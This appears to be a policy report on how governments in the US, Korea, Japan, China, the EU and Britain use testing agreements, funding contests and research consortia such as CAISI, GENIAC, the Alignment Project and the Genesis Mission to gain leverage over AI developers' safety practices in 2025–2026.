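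Agreeing to testing gave the five companies free work from specialists who know government secrets, and let them tell customers that officials had examined their models. They may also have hoped to make compulsory testing look unnecessary. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it values the arrangement. Fear of the reporting rule in Biden's order cannot be the main reason the companies agreed, since OpenAI and Anthropic continued after Trump revoked the rule and the other three announced their agreements more than a year later.

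These reasons are enough to secure access, but they are weakest when a test threatens a valuable release. A developer would then need another reason to keep cooperating, such as a large government contract or a law.

### Money, leadership and secrecy

The centre that signed these agreements receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. SEMATECH's federal grant was ten times as large, before adjusting for inflation. On its own budget, the centre must examine foreign models as well as those from five companies that release new ones every few months.

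The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, who announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the head of NIST was also acting director of the centre, which by then had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the president's wider effort to replace "AI" with "SI".

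The end of public reporting was more serious than the change of name. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays a newspaper story citing several people familiar with the matter. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

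Officials can defend some secrecy. Criminals could learn from a detailed account of how a model helped to plan a cyberattack, and companies may share more if they know rivals and journalists won't see the results. But the government could publish a model's overall score without revealing the test questions. The Associated Press contrasts the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. Car buyers can use that data to compare cars, whereas people choosing between AI systems now have to rely mainly on what developers and their private testers publish.

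Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre could gain this support and still have its findings softened. The arrangement would be easier to trust if the centre were still publishing, because outsiders could then compare its findings with those of companies and independent researchers.

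The White House has meanwhile begun to organise its own tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that officials had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not say how the government would report the results. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information, reported that the administration later declined to release key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them. In September Trump also asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact.

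### Wide membership and real access

The consortium and the testing agreements have the same parent agency but require very different commitments. If Larch joins the consortium, it might send two engineers to meetings about test methods and comment on a draft standard. If it signs a testing agreement, officials may spend weeks trying to make its unreleased model do harm, perhaps with the safeguards switched off. Joining the consortium was a light enough commitment for more than 280 organisations to accept, while NIST's two announcements of testing agreements cover only five companies.

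A broad consortium is useful because universities and small firms may know testing methods that the government lacks, and because a standard written by many kinds of organisation is less likely to suit only the largest developers. But it is a poor way to gain access to a frontier model, since a developer has good reason not to reveal an unreleased product to a body that includes its competitors. NIST would have had to offer something valuable to overcome that reluctance. In a bilateral agreement, the developer reveals its model only to the government.

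The consortium and the testing agreements could support each other if the consortium wrote the tests and CAISI ran them on unreleased models. The 2026 task groups on evaluation methods and on chemical and biological security could write these tests. Outsiders would need to see at least summary results to know whether the methods worked on the most capable models, but CAISI has stopped publishing them.

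### The companies' own forum

Frontier developers also cooperate without a government partner. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members compare safety practices and fund some joint work. In 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. A warning from one company about a new jailbreak can help all the others.

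The forum and several philanthropic donors also created the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers for work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. It started with a little over $10 million, about what the US government gives its testing centre in a year. The fund resembles a safety set-aside, but no government required it and its backers can decide how much to give.

Companies may speak more freely in such a forum than in front of officials who could later regulate them. But the forum gives the public less assurance, because members decide what to disclose to one another and no outside body has a right to check. Under the testing agreements, government specialists can at least look for dangers that a developer has missed or would prefer not to mention.

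## Publicly backed AI consortia in Europe and Asia, 2023–2026

CAISI does not pay the companies whose models it tests, but several governments in Asia and Europe give companies money or computing time, which they can withhold if a company refuses a condition. They have mostly used that leverage to build up domestic industry. Britain's Alignment Project spends its whole budget on safety research, but it funds outside researchers and imposes no duties on the frontier developers that help fund it.

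| Programme | What the state gives | Who chooses the work | What participants must do | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's national model contest | Chips, data and research money | Company-led teams, within the ministry's rules | Train a model from scratch and survive regular cuts | A small part of the score |
| Japan's GENIAC | Computing | Developers propose projects and the state selects | Finish within a cycle of about six to eight months | Not among the main stated aims |
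| China's innovation consortia | State research projects | The state sets priorities and companies lead | Deliver the project | Mostly left to regulation |
| EU AI factories | Computing time and technical help | Developers propose projects and public bodies select | Use the time for the approved project | A stated aim, with binding rules in a separate law |
| Britain's Alignment Project | Grants, computing and expert advice | Researchers propose projects and panels select | Report progress and results | The purpose of the fund |

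### South Korea's contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). In August the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported that the ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months.

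Each of the five teams was a consortium. ETRI, a government-funded research institute, joined the one led by NC AI. The teams competed for state support and had little reason to share what they learned with each other.

The ministry planned to spend about 200 billion won (roughly $150 million) on the five teams, according to The Asia Business Daily. Inven Global reported that each would get 2.8 billion won for data, and access to a shared pool of data worth 10 billion won and broadcast video worth another 20 billion. Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research had priority for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got none that year because the government had picked them to supply GPUs for lease. Losing the ministry's support would therefore probably have hurt those two less than it would have hurt Upstage, a start-up.

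### How Korea eliminated two teams in January 2026

The ministry scored the models out of 100 in the first round. Benchmark tests counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts for 35 and a panel of 49 professional users for 25. Digital Today reports that a ten-point benchmark run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, covered safety, reliability, mathematics, knowledge and long texts. Korea's AI Safety Institute helped with the safety and reliability parts.

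NC AI had the lowest total and was eliminated. Naver Cloud's total was high enough to advance, but the ministry eliminated it because its model was not independent enough. Teams could use open-source designs, but they had to reset the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, before training their own models. Naver Cloud's model reused an image-processing component from the Chinese company Alibaba with its trained weights.

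The ministry wanted Korea to be able to run and improve its models even if a foreign supplier cut off access. It required every team to be independent, whatever its score, and enforced this against one of the country's largest technology companies. Safety only added points, so a team with a poor safety result could make up for it elsewhere. The ministry could also have set a minimum for safety, for example by refusing to advance any model that gave usable instructions for making a weapon.

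With only three teams left, the ministry invited applications for a fourth place. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project* explains that the ministry offered the newcomer the equivalent of 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs and delayed the next evaluation to August so that the new team would also have six months to develop its model. Motif Technologies, a start-up that the ministry had rejected in 2025, won the place.

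### The dispute over the second cut

Motif's model then scored 47 on an international index of AI performance, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31). The ministry eliminated Motif in August 2026. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The other three teams were still in the contest in October.

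The index was worth only 25 of the 100 points. Another 15 came from a new version of the NIA benchmark, in which safety was one of seven subjects. The ministry at first withheld the names and scores of the category winners. It released them after criticism but still did not publish each team's total. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) gives the average NIA score as 13.05 and the best as 13.4.

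These two numbers limit how much safety could have mattered. The four scores add up to 52.2 and the highest was 13.4, so the lowest was at least 52.2 − (3 × 13.4), or 12.0. The best and worst teams were at most 1.4 points apart on all seven subjects together. By comparison, the first and last teams were five points apart in the user evaluations and 2.4 points apart in the expert evaluations, according to An (2026), in *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three 'National AI' Teams*.

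Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that no single item had decided the result and that Motif had done less well on usability. Safety might have made the difference if the totals were almost equal, but nothing in the scores or Ryu's explanation suggests that it did. Publishing each team's safety result would have shown whether it did, and would also have given Korean companies useful information about the models they were expected to adopt.

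Kim (2026) reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* that the ministry said it had agreed on the criteria with the four teams and changed them every six months as AI advanced. ("Dokpamo" is a Korean abbreviation of the project's name.) Regular eliminations are a good opportunity to introduce a safety condition, since every team wants to stay in and the ministry is already revising the rules. The teams' role in writing the criteria could be an obstacle, because none has an obvious reason to propose a test it might fail.

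### Safety testing outside the contest

By August 2026, Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all of them after release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for officials to receive and inspect unreleased models. The government was paying for several companies' chips and data, but it had not arranged the kind of early access to models that CAISI had obtained without payment.

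The institute had kept its test results private since it opened in November 2024, but in June 2026 it decided to start publishing them gradually, according to Lee Na-yeon's *Shedding 'Blind' Evaluation* (2026). That same month, the American centre reportedly received its order to stop publishing.

### Korea's second programme

By the autumn of 2026 the 95% target looked much harder to reach than it had the year before. Officials were particularly struck by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The ministry decided to continue the contest but direct it more towards models for industry and public services. Two finalists were due in February 2027. The ministry also announced a separate project, starting in March 2027, to build a frontier model.

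The new project has a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), more than 20 times what the ministry had planned to spend on the original five teams. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs and the rest for training data. The state will invest the money as equity, and participating companies must match it with private funding.

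Two academics doubted that Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expected companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeded, leaving the contest's winners with few users. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to define its goal first, because next year's frontier will be different from today's. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) also quotes the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who argued that the two programmes serve different needs and that a frontier model would help Korea respond to cyberattacks.

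Bae presents safety as a reason to build the model, rather than as a condition on how the company builds it. The government will have unusual leverage because few Korean investors could replace its $3.5 billion, and as a shareholder it could ask for early testing or a say over release. But it will also be in a hurry to catch up with American and Chinese developers, so it may be reluctant to accept a delay for testing, even as a part owner.

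### Japan

Japan has spread its support across many developers. Its economy ministry, METI, and a public research agency called NEDO have run the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, or GENIAC, since February 2024. They provide computing power for developing foundation models and host a community where developers can meet. The first three cycles each lasted about six to eight months, and METI chose 16 projects for the fourth.

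Developers propose their own models, so GENIAC has no joint technical plan like the one ICOT's researchers followed in the 1980s. GENIAC's community is the part most like a research consortium, because developers can compare training methods before they compete for customers. METI's stated aims are to build up Japan's ability to develop generative AI and to promote its use in society. METI could still add a safety term to a new cycle without reopening old agreements, since each cycle begins with a new selection.

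The government has also planned much larger support for a single developer. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that it intended to provide about ¥1 trillion over five years to support a new company, which SoftBank, the AI firm Preferred Networks and others would set up to build a large domestic model. The government could impose conditions more easily on one company that depended on it for years than on dozens of short projects. But it would also find it harder to cut off that company's funding, because Japan would have no other national model to fall back on.

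Japanese law gives METI little power to enforce AI safety. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 directs companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate abuses and give guidance, but it contains no fines. Officials who wanted a binding safety duty would have to put it in a funding agreement.

### China

China's government uses the term "innovation consortium" for a company-led group of businesses, universities and institutes that takes on state research. The country's 2021 five-year plan supports these consortia and says they should undertake major national science and technology projects. The Communist Party repeated this policy in its October 2025 proposals for the next plan. Under the policy, companies lead the work on projects that serve priorities the state has chosen.

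An earlier scheme gave individual companies a similar role. In 2017 the science ministry named Baidu to lead a national platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba one for city management, Tencent one for medical imaging and iFlytek one for speech. In its 2019 guidelines, the ministry asked platform leaders to share tools and services with smaller firms and developers. The state wanted the leading companies' research to reach the rest of the industry. SEMATECH's exclusive contracts had at first prevented such spillovers.

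State-backed laboratories also work directly with companies. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen supplied the computing cluster that Huawei and its partners used in 2021 to train PanGu-α, an early Chinese large language model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models and studies their dangers. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. The framework sets warning levels for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but does not bind the companies that work with the laboratory.

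China's binding terms come from regulation. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination and privacy. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a consortium can develop a powerful model without an assessment until somebody wants to release it.

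Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance that government ministries had helped set up. They promised to test their models for dangers and maintain safety teams. These commitments are closer to a consortium's conduct condition than anything in the five-year plan, but they are voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking them.

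### The European Union

The EU funds shared supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, participating countries and three industry associations. Public representatives govern it, and the associations advise. A 2024 regulation allowed EuroHPC to set up "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with technical help for start-ups and researchers. EuroHPC had selected 19 by October 2025. Small companies can apply for free computing time for research and development.

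The European Commission plans up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, and announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025. Private investors are to pay a large part of the cost. In November 2025, the Commission launched a pilot of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. RAISE is meant to bring together computing, data and researchers from different countries, and its plans include basic research on safe frontier AI.

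Safety is first an aim in these programmes. The 2024 regulation has "trustworthy artificial intelligence" in its title, but a start-up can satisfy that aim by describing its project well. Horizon Europe has a more practical check. For many calls, evaluators must judge whether a proposed AI system is technically robust, which includes being reliable and able to cope with errors. This judgement normally counts towards the score for scientific quality, and a proposal that scores below three out of five for quality receives no grant. A weak answer can therefore contribute to a rejection, though evaluators consider much else under the same heading.

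The EU's strictest safety duties are in the AI Act of 2024, which applies whether or not a developer has public support. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, along with most work done before a product reaches the market. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must document it. For the most powerful models, the company must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

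If Larch trains a very large model in an AI factory and sells access to it in Europe, it has to test the model for dangers such as help with chemical weapons. If Larch refuses to give officials the information they need, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it. Larch would have the same duties if it had paid for its own computers.

The EU's standard grant agreement requires recipients to follow ethical principles and the applicable law, and lets the funder reduce or end a grant after a serious breach. A company that broke the AI Act while spending a Horizon grant could therefore be fined and lose the grant. The fine would usually matter more to a large developer, while losing the grant would matter more to a university or start-up. Work by universities and start-ups is often exempt from the Act, however, because it is still at the research stage.

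This arrangement resembles the one behind the Army's vaccine contract, which could leave safety to the FDA. European officials can award computing time without writing safety tests into every award, because a regulator can act once a company puts its model on the market. But the research exemption leaves a gap, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it if thieves copy it or the developer uses it internally. An access term in the computing award could cover that period.

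### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The first funders included AISI, its Canadian counterpart, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, but gives no figure for Microsoft's.

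In the other programmes in this section, the state pays companies and could ask for something in return. The Alignment Project also takes money from companies, so companies might influence the state instead. AISI could lose contributions if it funded research that embarrassed a donor.

Researchers applied with a short outline, which had to satisfy AISI's experts on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applied, from 42 countries, and that AISI invited 101 to submit full proposals. An AISI expert then spent several weeks helping each shortlisted team with its plan and budget. That expert could not sit on the panel that judged the final version, because they might be inclined to defend a proposal they had helped write. Sixty projects won funding.

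Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million, and the first projects vary widely. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could guide the behaviour of AI systems, including what an AI should remember or forget. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language.

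### Whether the donors can influence the grants

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support. This is believable for the first round because full proposals were due by October 2025, and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, after reviewers had assessed a large pool.

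The rules give less protection against company influence in the future. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" after the independent panel has assessed a proposal. A company could use this step to favour research that suits its own methods. The Health Effects Institute gives its sponsors no such say over individual studies.

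Some members of the advisory board also have ties to developers or applicants. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won one of the grants. There is no evidence that any of them took part in a decision about their own organisation. Alignment is a small field, and a board without such ties would exclude many of the field's leading researchers. AISI requires reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but its procedure would be easier to trust if it also published which advisers had recused themselves from which decisions.

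Researchers funded by the Alignment Project are paid monthly after submitting reports, must report their findings at the end, and usually cannot negotiate the agreement. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that researchers own their inventions but must grant the project a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. Universities and non-profits receive grants, while a company may receive venture capital in exchange for shares. Funders decide case by case whether to restrict publication, and private investors may want some results kept confidential. Such restrictions could prevent the public from learning that a donor's safeguards do not work.

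The published terms place no comparable obligations on the frontier developers that donate. OpenAI and Microsoft do not have to adopt a method that works, open an unreleased model to the grant holders or delay a product. AISI does test unreleased models, but under separate arrangements with developers. The fund only sets aside resources for safety research, and it cost the companies little.

AISI also cannot count on the set-aside continuing. When the government announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. AISI later reported on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

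## The Genesis Mission Consortium, 2025–2026

AI companies helped pay for Britain's Alignment Project, although a government institute ran it. The US Energy Department has attracted much larger contributions to the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific research with AI. In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, about eight times the budget of the department's first big funding call. The department has little financial leverage over these companies, but it controls laboratories, data and classified work that they cannot easily find elsewhere.

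### The executive order

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He wanted the Energy Department to train AI models on the government's scientific data and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

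The order requires the department to build the American Science and Security Platform, which is to combine supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific models, datasets and robotic laboratories. For example, an AI agent might propose a thousand battery materials, simulate them on a supercomputer and send the ten most promising to a robotic laboratory, which would make and test them. The model could then learn from the results. Trump gave the department 270 days to try to demonstrate an early version on at least one problem from a list of 20 or more, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and computer chips.

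The department may work with outside partners through CRADAs and other agreements. To prepare for this, the Secretary of Energy has to:

- write standard agreements for partnerships, data use and the sharing of models;
- decide who may own, license and sell inventions, including those that come from experiments directed by AI;
- apply strict and uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity to outside collaborators;
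- vet everyone who seeks access to the platform and related federal resources.

These duties concern security and intellectual property. The partnerships must also "maximize public benefit", which an official could read as including safety, but the word "safety" does not appear in the order. The Secretary must report to the President every year on the platform, the research and the partnerships. The report does not have to cover accidents or dangerous capabilities, and the order does not require the department to publish it.

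LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that the order could not provide new funding or legal authority. The department could set terms for using its own money and data, but it gained no power over developers that did not take part. LawAI also saw a timely opportunity to modernise oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful purposes.

### How the consortium works

In December 2025 the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including AMD, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. According to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025), the organisations either had expressed interest in the mission or were already working on related projects with the department and its laboratories.

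The Department of Energy launched the consortium on February 9, 2026. The department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists its tasks as finding partners for members, publicising funding calls, executing agreements and tracking projects. TechWerx administers the consortium. RTI International, an independent research institute, operates TechWerx under a partnership intermediary agreement with the department. MeriTalk describes that agreement as part of a pilot programme.

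The consortium has four working groups. One covers building and validating AI models, and another covers combining datasets and setting standards for them. A third deals with supercomputers and cloud services, and the fourth with robots and other automation.

Members are supposed to drive the groups' work. RTI expects them to form teams within the groups, and those teams would do research under later project agreements. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships* lists model validation and reliability among the groups' topics. Validation checks whether a model does its intended job, so a model that predicts protein shapes would pass if its predictions matched experiments, even if someone could also use it to design a toxin.

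The launch announcement mentions no dues, votes or duties for members. On its collaboration web page, the Department of Energy simply invites interested organisations to get in touch. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, paid half the cost of a joint programme and voted on how to run it. The Genesis consortium resembles a matchmaking service more than a joint laboratory, because the announcement gives it no common research budget.

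The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) explains that a company does not need to join the consortium to receive research money, and that receiving money does not make it a member. If officials expelled Larch, the invented AI developer, it would lose contacts and publicity but could still apply for funding. Membership alone therefore gives the department little leverage, even if the rules for members are strict.

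### From application to signed agreement

The department opened its funding call in March 2026 and expected to spend $293.76 million. Small teams could receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI gave them a measurable advantage in a particular research task. They needed partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities or non-profits. Large teams could receive roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years and had to include both a national laboratory and a company.

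An award goes through these steps:

1. The applicants form a team. The consortium will help them find partners, but they do not have to use it.
2. The team applies under one of the department's research topics.
3. The department reviews the application and selects the winners.
4. The department and the lead institution negotiate an other transaction. As the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* shows, it includes appendices on technical goals, patents and data.
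5. The team members negotiate a separate project agreement with one another. Teams that include a national laboratory may sign an "AI Bridge" agreement, which divides the rights to the data and models they create.
6. After about six months, the department decides whether a small team may compete for a larger award. It expects only a small fraction to win one.

(National laboratories receive their money through their existing contracts with the department, so they do not sign an other transaction.)

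Officials can ask for safety terms during the negotiation and at the six-month review. Their leverage depends on how much the recipient needs the award. The department expected all the companies in a project together to receive at most about 20% of the requested budget. Each company also had to pay at least 20% of the cost of its own research, or half the cost of demonstrations.

Suppose Larch is the only company on a team requesting $10 million over three years. It could receive about $2 million and would have to add at least $500,000 of its own. A start-up might accept demanding terms for that money, but a frontier developer could easily do without it. If every project followed the 20% guideline, companies would receive about $59 million from the whole call. The October pledges were worth about 40 times as much.

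Universities and laboratories had more reason to accept the department's terms. In late April, officials reported "an unusually large number of applications".

### Terms on security and safety

In July 2026 the department added terms for this funding call to its contract with Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Fermilab's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* requires the laboratory to include these terms in its agreements with other recipients. The same clause appears in the contract of Brookhaven National Laboratory (2026).

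The clause's security terms require participants to disclose foreign ties and to work in the United States unless they obtain a waiver. The department can exclude a person or organisation that it considers a risk, restrict access to data, withhold payment or end the agreement. Participants cannot appeal its decision on a security review.

Projects with proprietary data face further restrictions. Participants need permission to transfer non-public data or inventions from the project to an entity controlled by a country of concern, such as China or Russia. For two years after the agreement ends, they also need permission to transfer them to other foreign-controlled entities.

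These restrictions exempt free licences to the general public, such as open-source licences. Larch would therefore need permission to license a project's model privately to a Chinese company, but the clause appears to let Larch release the model openly, and the same company could then download it. The exemption makes sense if officials mainly want to stop foreign rivals from gaining private access to American research, but it offers no protection against a model that is dangerous whoever uses it.

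The department did not include an AI safety duty in the laboratory clause or in its answers to applicants. Its sample agreement for other recipients, reproduced in Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, has nine sections on matters such as security, intellectual property and reporting, but no section heading refers to AI safety. The stated purpose includes "the development and deployment of self-improving AI models". Such a model may change after testing, so a single test before release would not be enough.

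Officials could deal with this without rewriting the standard agreement, because they negotiate milestones separately for each project. One milestone might require a team to retest its model after every major update. Another might require biologists to assess whether a protein-design tool could help somebody make a poison. The department already funds the development of similar tools, for designing enzymes, in one of the large projects, which the University of Washington leads.

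Some of the research topics do include reliability requirements. Teams that model the electricity grid should measure the uncertainty in their predictions, and some must let grid operators understand and check the AI's recommendations. These requirements come close to safety terms because a bad recommendation could contribute to a blackout. But they cover only one product in one use, and do not require Larch to find out whether its general-purpose model can help with a cyberattack.

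CAISI tests for such dangers under its separate agreements with developers. Its parent agency, NIST, joined the Genesis Mission in August 2026, but announced that it would contribute through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The department could still connect the two efforts by giving companies access to a valuable dataset only if they let CAISI test the resulting model.

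### Growth in the first year

The consortium grew quickly. By July 2026 it included all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. That month, the department announced that partners had committed more than $800 million in support, including computing, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). The consortium was also starting to bring in universities.

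Google contributed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units by which developers charge for use of their models. In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, Host (2026) quotes an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks who expected companies to invest first and earn revenue later. A scientist who builds a project around one company's model may well keep paying for it after the free credits run out.

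The pledges of October 2026 were larger. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Eight others, including Anthropic and Google, together promised about $700 million. Wilkinson does not say whether the $2.4 billion includes the commitments announced in July.

Credits are also harder to value than cash. A company can price them at its normal rates, although providing the service may cost it much less, especially if the computers would otherwise stand idle. The pledges show that the companies want to take part, but the $2.4 billion probably overstates what they are giving up.

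Public spending grew as well. The department announced 278 research awards in July, and according to Wilkinson, companies took part in more of them than any other kind of organisation. In October it added 12 large awards worth $159 million and six small ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the sum of the two announcements. In one of the large projects, Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a computer simulation of its experimental fusion machine.

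Japan became the mission's first foreign partner in June 2026. The two governments plan to spend $1 billion over five years, half from each, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Eleven joint teams from American national laboratories and 12 Japanese research institutions will work on subjects such as quantum computing, fusion and automated laboratories, with access to both countries' supercomputers, including Japan's Fugaku. The agreement mainly connects public laboratories, so it gives neither government much new leverage over frontier AI developers.

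### The dispute over research funds

As the mission grew, reports appeared that the Energy Department was diverting money from other research to pay for it. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, disputed these reports in an interview with Zhang for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

Scientists had reason to worry, because the executive order had brought no new money and the department planned to pay for the funding call from its "prior and current fiscal year funds". But this wording does not prove that the department diverted money, since Congress may have approved some of those funds for AI research. To settle the dispute, an auditor would have to compare what each research programme was due to receive with what it got.

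The dispute also affects the department's leverage. If ordinary research grants shrink while Genesis grows, universities and laboratories will depend more on Genesis and find its terms harder to refuse. The department will gain no more influence over Larch, which has other sources of money.

### Public and private spending

*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. In October, Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. The federal commitment is about 0.7% of the four companies' planned spending.

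SEMATECH's federal grant was much larger relative to the industry. At $100 million a year, it equaled about 4.5% of the $2.2 billion spent on research in 1991 by the six chip specialists that Irwin and Klenow studied.

The $100 million federal grant looks larger still when compared only with research on commercial chip manufacturing. Webre forecast that $250 million a year would raise that research by about a third, which implies that firms were already spending around $750 million a year on it. The grant equaled about 13% of that amount.

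| Public money | Private spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission: over $5 billion committed | $740 billion of capital spending by four companies in 2026 | 0.7% |
| SEMATECH: $100 million a year | $2.2 billion of research by six members in 1991 | 4.5% |
| SEMATECH: $100 million a year | About $750 million of manufacturing research a year, implied by Webre's estimate | 13% |

The ratios are only roughly comparable. SEMATECH's grant was an annual payment, whereas agencies may spend the Genesis money over several years. The chip makers' figures cover research, while the four companies' capital spending covers data centres and equipment, and in Amazon's case warehouses. Irwin and Klenow's sample of six firms excludes large SEMATECH members such as IBM and AT&T, whose research budgets would lower the 4.5% figure. The four companies do not include developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

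Some of these problems are too small to close the gap. Even if only a quarter of the $740 billion were relevant, the Genesis ratio would rise to just 2.7%, still well below 4.5%. SEMATECH's grant also went to a consortium that the chip makers controlled, while companies can expect only a minor share of the Genesis funding call. The Energy Department therefore has even less financial leverage over large companies than the ratio suggests.

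### What the government still controls

The national laboratories are probably the department's best source of leverage. They have powerful X-ray sources, nuclear research facilities and scientists with decades of experience, and a company would need years to build anything similar. A developer that wants to test its models on real experiments will need repeated access, which the department could withdraw if the developer broke a safety term.

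Data gives the department leverage mainly at the start. In the executive order, Trump called the federal scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world. Some are already public, so the department cannot ask for much in return for them. It can demand more for unpublished datasets, but only before handing them over. Once Larch has trained a model on the data, officials cannot easily remove what the model has learned.

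The government also decides who may do classified work. A developer that wants to help design nuclear weapons or assess their safety needs clearances, secure computers and an official customer. The department could require such a developer to let the department's laboratories examine its model first. Developers that sell only to the public would have no reason to agree.

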